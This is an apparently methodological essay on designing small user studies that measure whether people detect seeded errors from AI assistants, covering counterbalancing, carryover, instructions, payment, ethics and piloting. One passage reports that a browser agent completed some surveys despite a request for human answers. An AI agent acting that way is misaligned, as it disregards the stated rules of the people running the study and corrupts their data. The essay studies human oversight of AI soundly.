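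Showing each participant a single failure after a long run of correct outputs requires many participants, since each person supplies only one wrong output. It also works poorly within subjects, because someone who catches the failure with the first interface will trust the second one less. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only once they had evidence of mistakes. A long run of correct outputs could therefore use up much of the session without changing how much people rely on the assistant. A pilot could compare runs of two and six correct outputs before the team commits to the longer version.

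If researchers want to know how people adapt to assistants of different reliability, they should make the failure rate the experimental factor, as Anthis and colleagues did. Each participant should experience only one rate, because using an unreliable assistant would affect how they behave with a reliable one. All participants should also see some of the same wrong outputs, so that a difference in detection can't be due to one group getting easier errors.

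Such studies need many participants, especially when the failure rate is low. If each participant does eight tasks, collecting 48 wrong outputs takes 12 participants at a 50% failure rate, 24 at 25% and 60 at 10%. The failure rate can also have only a modest effect on checking. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with highly transparent advice rejected wrong advice less often when the automation was more reliable, by a little under half a standard deviation. Across the study as a whole, reliability had no clear effect on how often people rejected wrong advice.

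A study that only describes how people work with an assistant can use the live system without controlling how often it fails. The researchers should then record every failure, its position and whether it was visible, so that readers can tell whether a participant who rarely checked had encountered three errors or none.

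## Assigning people to systems and tasks

After choosing the tasks and wrong outputs, a team has to decide who uses which system, on which tasks and in what order. With a dozen participants, a careless plan can make two equally good systems look different or hide a real difference between them.

### Comparing people with themselves

Some people check almost everything and others check very little, whichever system they use. Suppose one participant catches eight of ten errors with system A and seven with system B, and another catches four with A and three with B. The difference between the participants is four times the difference between the systems. This matters little in a within-subjects study, because researchers compare each person's own two scores, and both participants catch one more error with A. In a between-subjects study, the careful participant might use only B and the careless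 one only A, and B would look much better.

How many participants this saves depends on how similar each person's two scores are. If ρ is the correlation between people's scores with the two systems, and scores vary equally with both, a between-subjects study needs more people by a factor of:

2 / (1 − ρ)

If people's scores on the two systems are uncorrelated, a between-subjects study needs twice as many people as a within-subjects study to be equally precise, because each person in a within-subjects study supplies a score for both systems. The factor rises to four at a correlation of 0.5 and to eight at 0.75. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025), a review of within-subjects designs in economics, reports the same range of four to eight for some cases. A within-subjects study of 12 people could therefore be as precise as a between-subjects study of 48 to 96.

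When each participant uses several systems, using one may change how they behave with the next, because people get better with practice and get tired. *Ptolemy* (2026) compared three interfaces for exploring data. Participants spent about 17 minutes with each, had a break and received $75. The researchers still thought that the long exposure to a new tool might have affected how engaged people were later in the session.

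Practice and fatigue build up regardless of which system comes first, so researchers can balance them by varying the order. Carryover is harder to balance because it depends on which system the participant has just used. For example, someone who has used an interface that highlights the agent's search filters may keep looking for filters in an interface that doesn't.

People who see both systems may also guess what the researchers hope to find and rate the newer-looking one more favorably. Even if they don't, comparing the systems directly draws their attention to whatever differs. List describes an experiment by Gneezy in which people judged a car seller who lied about a car's condition. The lie cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Among people who judged only the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who judged both cases.

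The same problem affects ratings in user studies, where an interface may seem slow only because the participant has just used a faster one. Giving each interface to a separate group doesn't make the ratings neutral, though. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, pointed out that receiving a single treatment is also a context. Someone who has tried only one interface and rates it "easy to use" must be comparing it with something unknown to the researchers.

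### When separate groups are better

Between-subjects designs are better when the effect of one condition lasts. For example, someone who has watched a training video about typical agent errors can no longer serve as an untrained participant. If everyone did the "no training" condition first, practice and fatigue would affect only the trained condition.

Sometimes researchers want to measure the lasting effect itself. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* examined how well people do a task alone after doing a similar one with an assistant. The assisted task had to come first, so the researchers could not swap the order and used between-subjects designs.

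Another reason to use separate groups is that skill with one system can interfere with using the other. MacKenzie's *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* gives the example of typing on keyboards with different layouts. Two coding assistants that use the same shortcut for opposite actions could cause similar trouble.

Long tasks may leave no choice. METR's participants worked for eight hours with one model, and few people would agree to do that twice.

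Researchers can also combine the designs. For instance, every participant could use both interfaces, while half get an assistant that fails on 25% of tasks and half get one that fails on 50%. This keeps the comparison of interfaces precise and avoids exposing anyone to both failure rates.

A within-subjects design is usually the only practical option for comparing two interfaces with a dozen people. If the correlation between a person's scores on the two interfaces is 0.5, splitting the dozen into two groups of six, one per interface, would give about the same precision as a within-subjects study of three people.

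### Two systems, two task sets, four groups

Participants cannot usefully do the same task twice. Someone who discovers with system A that the agent searched the wrong city will already know this when repeating the task with system B. Comparing two systems therefore requires two sets of tasks.

The task sets should be as similar as possible. In Zhou and colleagues' shopping tasks, for example, participants bought office supplies in one run and fitness items in the other. Matching is never perfect, so each set also has to appear with each system. Otherwise a system can seem better because its tasks were easier, which was the problem with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second experiment.

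Participants can use the two systems in either order, and each system can be paired with either task set, which makes four groups. The last column of the table shows the result for each group in an invented study where System A's true advantage is 10 percentage points, set 2 is 10 points harder than set 1, and practice raises scores by 6 points in the second half.

| Group | First half | Second half | A's score minus B's |
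|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with set 1 | B with set 2 | 14 |
| 2 | A with set 2 | B with set 1 | −6 |
| 3 | B with set 1 | A with set 2 | 6 |
| 4 | B with set 2 | A with set 1 | 26 |

A study with only one of these groups could find anything from A scoring 6 points lower to A scoring 26 points higher. The average across the four groups is 10 points, which is the true difference. Practice helps each system in two groups, and the harder set hurts each system in two groups, so both effects cancel in the average.

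They cancel exactly only if the groups are the same size, so the number of participants should be a multiple of four. Tossing a coin for each person is a poor way to get equal groups. *Pairs of Latin Squares to Counterbalance Sequential Effects and Pairing of Conditions* makes the general point that random ordering balances out in the long run, but any particular random sequence may be unacceptable. If twelve people each toss a coin to decide which system comes first, the split will be eight to four or worse about 39% of the time.

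It is better to shuffle the four groups, assign one to each of the first four participants, and shuffle again for the next four. If someone drops out or the recording fails, the replacement participant takes the same place in the plan. The team should write down the full list of assignments before the first session, so nobody is tempted to give a struggling participant the easier system first.

The plan also has to fit the sequence of seeded failures. Suppose a study of twelve people uses six patterns of right and wrong outputs, with two people per pattern. Those two people can be split between groups 1 and 3, or between groups 2 and 4, so that every pattern occurs with both orders and both pairings. The team also needs a correct and a wrong output for most of the tasks, since the output for the same task will be right for some participants and wrong for others.

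### Three or four systems

Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, too many for a small study. Four orders are enough if they form a Latin square, a grid in which each system appears once in every row and once in every column. If each row is one participant's order, every system comes first once, second once, and so on.

The simplest square moves everything along by one place: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Its weakness is that B comes immediately after A in three of the four rows, so B would get most of whatever carries over from A. A balanced Latin square avoids this:

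| Participant | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each system comes immediately after every other system exactly once. A is followed by B in row 1, D in row 2 and C in row 4. B is followed by D in row 1, C in row 2 and A in row 3. C is followed by A in row 2, D in row 3 and B in row 4. D is followed by C in row 1, B in row 3 and A in row 4.

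MacKenzie gives a rule for building such squares for any even number of systems. The top row is A, B, the last letter, C, the second-to-last letter, D, and so on. Each later row replaces every letter in the row above with the next letter of the alphabet, and the last letter with A.

The rule doesn't work for three systems, because no single square has each system immediately follow both of the others. If one row is ABC, the row that starts with C cannot have B second, because B is already second in ABC. That row must be CAB, which leaves BCA as the third. In these orders, B always comes right after A, C comes right after B, and A comes right after C, except when they start a row. The other possible square, ACB, BAC and CBA, has the opposite pattern. Using both squares covers all six orders, so each system immediately follows each of the others twice. Penn State's *15.3*, part of an online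 statistics course, gives the general rule that an even number of conditions needs one square and an odd number needs two. The University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator* produces both kinds of design.

Three task sets can be paired with three systems in six ways. Crossing these pairings with the six possible orders of the systems gives 36 combinations, so a full plan needs 36 people.

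Few studies of this kind have 36 participants, but smaller plans keep most of the benefits. The simplest is to give everyone the task sets in the same order and vary only the order of the systems. With six people, one for each order, every system appears twice with every set and twice in every position. However, set 3 always comes last, so a low score on it could mean that its tasks are hard or that people are tired. This doesn't favour any system on average, but it makes the results harder to explain.

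With 18 people, the number in Ziegler's map study, a team can combine each of the six system orders with each of three task-set orders (1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2). Each system is then used with each task set twice in each position. This balances everything except which set follows which, and that rarely matters if the tasks are unrelated.

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three data analysis assistants based on GPT-4 Turbo, using a fixed task order. One was an ordinary chat that solved the whole task at once. Another worked step by step and let users edit its assumptions and code at each step. The third divided the task into assumptions, a plan and code, all of which users could edit.

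Eighteen people who regularly analysed data each did six tasks, two with each of three systems. The researchers used a Latin square to vary the order of the systems but kept the tasks in the same order, so participants always did the first two tasks with whichever system came first. The researchers made the datasets messier to make the assistant fail, for instance by mixing upper and lower case. Before the study, they ran each task ten times on each system, and the assistant failed every time.

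Sessions with three conditions lasted around two and a half hours, counting breaks. Each system took about 50 minutes, including a ten-minute tutorial and a five-minute warm-up.

Participants eventually solved 101 of the 108 tasks, partly because the experimenter gave them hints, at most two per task, when they declared a task finished with an error still in it. They needed 31 hints: 13 with the chat, 10 with the version that had an editable plan and 8 with the step-by-step version. These differences could easily be due to chance, and completion times didn't differ clearly either. Participants reported feeling more in control with the two editable systems. The rotation guards against a simple order effect, but people may still have liked editing more because they had also used a system without it.

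### HANSEL: fourteen people and eight alternating tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared HANSEL, a tool that reopens the web pages an agent relied on, with a chat interface that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both interfaces also offered the full record of the agent's steps. All 14 participants had used conversational AI before, but eight had never used an agent mode.

Sessions lasted 60 to 70 minutes. After a tutorial on both interfaces, participants did eight tasks, with up to five minutes for each. In each task, they saw a request and the agent's answer, then submitted the answer they believed was correct, either the agent's or their own. They could search the web.

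The researchers chose eight tasks, two of each of four types, and each participant did one task of each type with each interface. The agent was right on four tasks and wrong on four, and the published descriptions of the errors show which answers were wrong. Everyone did the tasks in the same order and changed interface after every task. The two groups differed only in which interface they used first.

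| Task | Type | Agent's answer | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Savings from a children's museum membership | Price calculation | Right | HANSEL | Chat |
| 2. Flight forum discussion with the most replies | Sorting or filtering | Wrong | Chat | HANSEL |
| 3. Cheapest NordicTrack product at Best Buy | Selection | Wrong | HANSEL | Chat |
| 4. Savings from art museum passes | Price calculation | Right | Chat | HANSEL |
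| 5. Reviews of the most-played Steam Deck game | Retrieval | Right | HANSEL | Chat |
| 6. Cheapest student apartment in Detroit | Selection | Wrong | Chat | HANSEL |
| 7. Latest Reddit posts about a TV character | Sorting or filtering | Wrong | HANSEL | Chat |
| 8. Leading team in an American football division | Retrieval | Right | Chat | HANSEL |

HANSEL made checking faster and easier, but had no clear effect on accuracy:

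| Measure | HANSEL | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the submitted answer was correct | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 2.89 | 4.39 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |
| Correct answers submitted | 46 of 56 | 42 of 56 |
| When the agent was right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| When the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |

After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, Zhang and colleagues estimate that HANSEL saved about 43 seconds per task. The estimate is 45 seconds when they include tasks that ended in a wrong answer, so leaving those tasks out doesn't explain the saving. The differences in time, effort and confidence are all statistically significant. The difference in accuracy is four answers and could easily be due to chance.

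In screen recordings, participants using the chat interface often repeated the agent's search in an ordinary browser, which may explain some of the time they took. With HANSEL, they finished 23 of the 46 correctly answered tasks without leaving the tool, compared with 2 of 42 with chat.

The rise in confidence is a little worrying because accuracy hardly changed. Some participants accepted the agent's answer after checking only whether it had taken the expected steps, not whether the steps were right.

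### What alternation balances

Alternating between interfaces is a good way to deal with practice and fatigue. Group 1 uses HANSEL in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 and chat in positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the average positions are 4 and 5. Group 2 uses the reverse order. If participants did four tasks with one interface and then four with the other, the average positions would be 2.5 and 6.5. Swapping the order between groups would still balance this, but fatigue would affect each person's comparison more.

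Every participant also saw two right and two wrong answers in each interface, and each task appeared with both interfaces. The comparison between HANSEL and chat is therefore fair in most respects.

The design is weaker for other comparisons, such as between right and wrong answers from the agent. Participants submitted the correct answer in 52 of 56 cases when the agent was right and in 36 of 56 when it was wrong. The agent's wrong answers may have misled people or given them more work. However, the agent was right on both price calculations and both retrieval tasks and wrong on all the sorting and selection tasks, which may be harder. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by preparing a right and a wrong answer for every task and varying which one people saw.

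The fixed task order causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that three of the tasks took significantly more or less time than the first. Those tasks may be harder or easier, or people may have sped up or slowed down during the session.

### What alternation cannot separate

Carryover is a more serious problem for the main result. Participants alternated between HANSEL and chat, so every task after the first came right after one done with the other system. The study therefore can't separate the effect of using HANSEL from the effect of having just used chat.

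A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *h* be the extra time that a task takes because the previous one used HANSEL, and *c* the extra time because the previous one used chat. If the two groups are equally large, the measured time saving is:

measured saving = true saving + ⅞ × (h − c)

The factor is seven eighths because the first of the eight tasks has no task before it. Suppose people learn from HANSEL's highlights where to look and finish the next chat task eight seconds sooner, while chat has no effect on the next HANSEL task. Then *h* is −8, *c* is 0, and the measured saving of 43 seconds understates a true saving of 50. If people instead become impatient with chat after using HANSEL and take eight seconds longer, the true saving is only 36. HANSEL is faster in both cases, but the same conclusion might not hold if the measured saving were smaller.

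From the third task on, everyone has used both interfaces, so a lasting lesson that helps equally with both doesn't affect the comparison. But a lasting lesson from HANSEL that helps only with chat would still make the two interfaces look more alike.

Some tasks must follow a task done with the same system so that short-lived carryover can be separated from the effect of the system. Penn State's course gives such a plan for two systems and four tasks, with one quarter of the participants assigned to each of the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. Across the four orders, each system follows itself three times and follows the other three times. Penn State's *15.5* explains that this keeps carryover from being mixed up with the difference between systems. This holds only if the carryover from A is the same whichever system comes next, which would not be true of a lesson that helps only with B.

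Most small studies should instead use blocks, with all the tasks for one system before any for the other. People then have time to get used to each system and can rate it before moving on. Blocks also leave more data free of carryover. If the HANSEL study had used blocks, the first half of every session, 56 trials in total, would have come before the participant used the other interface in a task. The alternating version has only 14 such trials, all on the museum membership task, where the agent was right, so they provide no data on catching errors.

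### When carryover is uneven

Blocks don't prevent carryover from the first system to the second. Swapping the order cancels the carryover only if it is equally strong in both directions. Suppose people catch 80% of errors with system A whether they use it first or second. With system B, they catch 60% if they use it first but 70% if they use it second, because they learned what to look for from using A.

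| | Used first | Used second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **System B** | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| **Gap** | 20 points | 10 points | 15 points |

For people who have used neither system before, A is better than B by 20 points, but a perfectly counterbalanced study would show a gap of only 15. If both systems had gained 10 points when used second, their averages would have been 85% and 65%, and the study would have shown the correct 20-point gap.

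Uneven carryover can reverse a ranking. *Carryover Effects (3 of 4)* gives an invented example in which condition A scores 8 when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, while condition B scores 5 and 15. A is 3 points ahead when each condition comes first, but B has the higher average across both positions, 10 to A's 9.

*Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (Ho and Min, 2025) shows that the usual estimate of the difference between two systems is a weighted average of the differences in the first and second halves of a study. The first half is equivalent to a between-subjects study, because nobody has used the other system yet. Researchers can therefore check for carryover by comparing the difference in the first half with the difference in the second.

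This check is easy to run, but its estimate is less precise than the full study's because the first half contains only half of the data and compares different people. If the correlation between a person's scores is 0.5, the margin of error is twice as wide as for the full study.

A small study will also rarely detect uneven carryover. Suppose twelve people each judge four wrong outputs with each system, and the results match the table exactly. Even if every judgment were independent, the margin of error would be about 25 points for the first-half gap and 24 for the second-half gap. The difference between the gaps would be 10 points, with a margin of about 35. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 150 people. MacKenzie recommends testing whether overall scores differ between the order groups, and treats a non-significant result as the desired outcome. With twelve people, a non-significant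 result is only weak evidence that carryover was even.

Researchers should not use this check to choose which data they analyse. In one traditional procedure, they test for uneven carryover, then use only the first half's data if the test is significant and all the data if it isn't. Penn State's *15.2* warns that this produces too many false positives, because the carryover test and the first-half comparison are strongly related. It is safer to choose the main analysis in advance and report both halves alongside it.

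Medical researchers reduce carryover by waiting until a drug has left the body, often for five or more of its half-lives. Nobody knows how long a checking habit lasts, but a ten-minute break won't remove it. Letting everyone practise with both systems before the first task may even out the carryover, but then the first half of the session is no longer free of it. HANSEL's participants had a tutorial on both interfaces, so even their first tasks were not completely free of carryover.

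Ho and Min advise against using counterbalanced designs to estimate an average effect unless practical constraints require it, because nobody can verify in advance that carryover will be equal in both orders. This seems too strict for a study with a dozen participants. In the example, carryover biases the result by 5 points, while a between-subjects comparison of the same twelve people would have a margin of error of at least 25 points. The advice is more convincing for larger studies, because adding participants reduces the margin of error but not the bias.

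The relevant gap also depends on who will use the system. The 20-point gap applies to newcomers. If a company's staff already use A and the company is considering B, the 70% that people achieve with B after using A is more relevant.

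## Instructing participants and running the sessions

Before the first task, participants form ideas about how carefully to check the AI's work from the consent form, the tutorial and the terms of payment. Opening the session with "We want to see whether you can spot the AI's mistakes" can spoil even realistic seeded errors, because it prompts participants to look for mistakes.

### Consent, tutorial and practice

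A consent form has to describe accurately what participants will do, but it doesn't have to name the behaviour under study. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics use chatbots for their own research tasks. During consent, they told participants that the study was about how people seek information with language models, but not that it focused on verification. They explained this in the interview afterwards, and no participant expressed concern.

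A tutorial that demonstrates how to find an error trains participants to check, which is fine if future users will get the same training. In a comparison, the tutorials for the two interfaces also have to match. If one shows participants how to open the evidence and the other only shows them how to type a request, the difference in training could explain any difference in the results.

Participants should also practise rejecting and correcting an output, because someone who can't find the controls may accept a wrong answer. They can practise on a correct example to avoid raising suspicion.

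### What to say about errors

A study measures different things depending on whether researchers say nothing about errors, warn participants that the assistant is sometimes wrong, or ask them whether each output is correct.

| Instruction | What the study measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | Whether people check without prompting | People may assume that the researchers have vetted the assistant |
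| "The assistant is sometimes wrong" | Whether people check when they know they may need to | People may be more alert than usual |
| "Is this output correct?" | Whether people can find an error when they look for one | Results probably overstate everyday checking |

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about YouTube videos in three rounds. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds and then, without notice, gave plausible wrong answers in the third. In that round, members of this group who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got about 20% of the questions right, roughly 30 percentage points less than people who hadn't watched it and had no assistant. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 in every group. The experiment didn't compare people who had and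 hadn't been warned, so it doesn't show whether a warning would have helped.

Other evidence suggests that a general warning changes little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people who received wrong information from AI, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it considered. In one of those studies, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students followed its diagnostic advice. One respondent in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) even said that a disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI, because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

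*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a more thorough attempt, in which participants used an AI fact-checker to help them judge whether sentences were accurate. They had to pass a comprehension quiz, and they read warnings about the fact-checker in the tutorial and on the task screen. When they saw its reasoning and verdicts, they still did worse than people without it on the cases it got wrong. Everyone who used the fact-checker saw warnings, so over-reliance might have been greater without the warnings.

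For most comparisons, it seems best to tell participants that the assistant is sometimes wrong. This is honest and resembles the notices on real products, and participants still miss plenty of errors to study. The instruction could be: "The assistant is often right but sometimes makes mistakes. Hand in an answer only when you would be willing to act on it." It should not give the number of errors or describe typical ones. Blanchard and colleagues report that people caught more errors when they knew where a system tended to fail.

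Asking participants outright whether an output is correct suits a study of how well an interface displays evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this in their second experiment. The two approaches also work well together. After the main tasks, the researcher can show participants the outputs whose errors they missed and ask whether each one is correct. Someone who now finds the error quickly probably didn't look for it before, while someone who still can't find it may lack the knowledge or evidence to do so.

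### When participants know the assistant is usually right

Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, have tested this kind of warning. In two experiments reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

The first experiment had 192 participants. Each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand.

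A tutorial taught participants ways to question the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% before a conversation with it to 71% afterward, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all its answers. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. This half did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall.

The second experiment gave people far more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, participants estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens, and gave a final estimate. One group also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

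This added up to about 16 hours of research per person, yet the group with the list averaged 73% accuracy and the other group 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4's own answers. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them tell the two apart, but not enough to raise their accuracy above the model's.

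The questions were hard, but the web contained useful evidence. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. This group was small and not randomly assigned, so we can't conclude from it that seeing the AI's answer held the others back. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat time spent researching, or confidence afterwards, as proof of effective checking.

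### Time limits and pay

A tight time limit can lower accuracy without making people less critical of the assistant. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave gave half of the participants 30 seconds per question. Accuracy on questions where the assistant was available was 52% without the limit and 39% with it. But people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong advice about equally often, 75% of the time without the limit and 72% with it.

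A minimum time can also distort checking. In the first wave of their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked people who reached a conclusion early to spend the rest of their 20 minutes verifying claims in the AI's answer. Those participants couldn't finish sooner by skipping checks. If people can leave as soon as they finish, every check takes time they could spend on something else, as it does at work. Researchers should choose one rule and apply it to every condition.

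Paying for accuracy might make people check more carefully, but the results are mixed. Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told people immediately whether they were right. People who consulted the assistant rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%. The experiment did not separate the effects of money and feedback, and feedback after each task would show participants which errors they had missed.

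Paying participants for accuracy may be less effective without such feedback. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people difficult questions about films and offered them mostly wrong AI advice. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions and got 17% right, compared with 5.4 questions and 10% for people without the payments. People with the same payments and no AI got 33% right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a bonus for reaching 80% accuracy slowed participants down but did not reduce over-reliance.

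The payment rule also has to account for both kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one. If three of eight outputs are wrong and the team pays $1 for each error caught, a participant who rejects everything earns the maximum of $3. If the team pays $1 for each correct decision instead, rejecting everything earns $3, accepting everything earns $5 and perfect checking earns $8. The second rule is much better, though perfect checking still earns only $3 more than accepting everything.

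### When participants turn to another AI

A participant who pastes the task into a better assistant can succeed without checking anything. Direct evidence suggests that this kind of AI use is rare in online research as a whole. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a recruitment platform, with their records of 712,930 study submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for at least one study, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of those submissions.

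The true rate may be higher because most of these workers also used other AI services. The risk is probably greater in a study of AI assistants, since Sehgal and colleagues found more outside help in longer studies, in better-paid studies and among heavier ChatGPT users. Payment rules did little to discourage it, as workers were paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly banned AI and the researchers had made a payment decision.

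Suspected AI use by participants can differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, based mainly on copying and pasting. Countermeasures had drawbacks, which the table shows with percentages from Xu and Malkin's experiments.

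| Countermeasure | Effect on AI use | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people not to use other AI | Suspected use on Prolific fell from 8% to 0%, which could be chance | Rules out one ordinary way of checking |
| Block copying and pasting | An estimated 28% or more on Mechanical Turk may still have used AI | 29% of answers were poor, and people can't paste a name into a search engine |
| Log typing and pasting | Reveals pasted answers but misses retyped ones | Collects personal data, which the consent form must disclose |
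| Record the screen | Makes hidden use harder | Invades privacy, and people may check more when someone can see them |

Precautions against participants using AI often fail. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data online. Of the 44 who had noticed participants using AI, 31 had taken precautions when designing the study.

Agents that operate a browser can now complete a whole survey on their own. Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026. A request for human answers stopped Claude in all 30 attempts, but Perplexity's agent still finished 7 of 30. Gemini's agent refused even without the request. Newer agents may behave differently, but adding the request takes almost no effort.

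With a dozen participants, the simplest safeguard against unapproved use of other AI is a supervised session with a shared screen. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed some academics using a second chatbot to check the first, so a complete ban on other AI isn't always sensible. If the study allows other AI, the team should record every use and also pre-test the tasks with other leading assistants.

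### Redone work and accidental hints

Participants can also ignore the assistant's output and do the task by hand. They may then get the right answer without noticing that the assistant was wrong, so their score will be weak evidence about the interface. Badly designed bonuses encourage this. Participants in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) described solving tasks themselves to collect a bonus even when they agreed with the AI. On tasks where the AI was better than people, average reliance on it fell from 0.73 to 0.30 with a fixed bonus.

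Redoing the work is a legitimate check if the participant compares the two results, so researchers shouldn't forbid it. They can instead choose tasks that take much longer to do than to check, and set a time limit. If checking takes 4 minutes in a pilot and doing the task by hand takes 15, a limit of 8 minutes allows time for a careful check but not for redoing the whole task. However, slow but careful participants may run out of time.

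Participants can also get help from the experimenter, as in the study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, where hints were part of the procedure. Even "Are you sure you're finished?" is a hint if the experimenter asks it only after a wrong answer. Writing a short list of permitted replies and asking the same closing question every time is safer. Ideally, the person running the session doesn't know which outputs are wrong. If a participant needs a hint to continue, the team should score the work as it stood before the hint.

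A live assistant may also correct itself. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants reached the right answer in 72 conversations on questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of these conversations, the model supported the right answer and did not clearly contradict itself later, so the participants in those 20 may have succeeded simply by believing it.

### Questions, thinking aloud and the interview

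Questions after each task can change how people approach the next one. If they are asked "Did you check the location?", they learn what to look at next time, so specific questions should come after all the tasks are finished.

Asking participants to rate their confidence may change how they answer. Participants in the film experiments could decline to answer. Without AI or payments, they declined 36% and 44% of the time in the first two experiments, but only 17% in the third, which asked for a confidence rating after every answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating encouraged guessing, so they dropped it, and participants then declined 32% of the time. These were separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Researchers who need confidence ratings should collect them in every condition, after the participant's decision is final.

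Asking participants to think aloud, saying what they are thinking as they work, can show why they trusted an output. But talking takes time, and having to explain a decision may prompt a check they wouldn't otherwise have made. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also asked participants about their reasons during the task. This worked for a study of how people verify, but it would make completion times hard to interpret.

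If time is an important measure, participants should work in silence. The researcher can replay parts of the screen recording in the interview and ask participants what they were thinking, although people may invent reasons afterwards. Alternatively, the researcher can add one untimed task at the end and have participants think aloud while they do it.

The interview should begin with open questions, such as how participants decided whether to use an answer. The researcher can then ask whether anything seemed suspicious and what participants thought the study was about. The researcher should reveal the errors only after these questions, because participants who know about an error may say they suspected it all along.

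### Checking at home and in the laboratory

People may check more in a laboratory because someone is watching and they have nothing else to do. Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with student volunteers and saw none of the browsing on other websites that was common among their online participants.

Participants may also check less because nothing depends on the answer yet. Six of the 16 academics observed by Visani Scozzi and colleagues put off checking outputs until they needed the information for work such as a thesis or a review. In a half-hour session, a researcher would record them as accepting an output they intended to check later.

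One remedy is to extend the task to the point where the participant has to use the answer. A participant who is finding an apartment for a student could have to write to the student and recommend one, or fill in an application with the address. For longer projects, the researcher can hold a second session a week later and ask which claims the participant has checked since the first. Neither method fully reproduces ordinary life.

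### Ethics and debriefing

A study that hides errors from participants needs approval from an ethics committee before recruitment starts. The application should explain why the study needs the concealment, what harm a false answer could do, and how participants will learn the truth.

Withholding the purpose of a study is easier to justify than lying about it. Researchers don't have to mention the seeded errors in the instructions, but they shouldn't claim to have verified every answer. If a participant asks whether the assistant can be wrong, the experimenter should say yes. Participants must be free to stop at any time.

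The harm a seeded error can do also depends on its subject. A wrong rent for an invented student is harmless, but a participant could remember a wrong drug dose. Participants should not receive false advice about their own health, money or legal position, even if the researchers plan to correct it an hour later.

Møller and colleagues ended their study by telling participants that the AI's information might have been deceptive. Participants also need to know which answers were false. A one-page sheet can list each seeded error they saw, with the right answer and a source for it. The researcher should explain that the team chose errors that are easy to miss, so that people don't leave feeling foolish. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data.

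People who leave early need the sheet too. In an online study, they won't see a debriefing on the last page, so the team should send it through the recruitment platform. If participants know each other, the researcher can ask them not to discuss the errors until the study is over, but shouldn't delay the corrections to keep the errors secret.

### What the pilot must show

A pilot should show that some participants catch each seeded failure and some miss it. It should also show that when the assistant's first output is wrong, participants can't complete the task by accepting it.

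The team can test the second requirement by scoring each wrong output, unchanged, as if a participant had submitted it. If an output passes, the answer key is too generous or the error doesn't matter. With a live assistant, the team also has to confirm that the planned error appeared in every pilot session.

The first requirement takes more pilot participants than the team might expect. If a study has eight tasks, each with a right and a wrong version, and each participant sees three wrong outputs, showing every error to three people takes eight participants. If all three catch an error or all three miss it, the team should show it to a few more people before dropping it, because an error that half of all people would catch has a 25% chance of producing one of these results.

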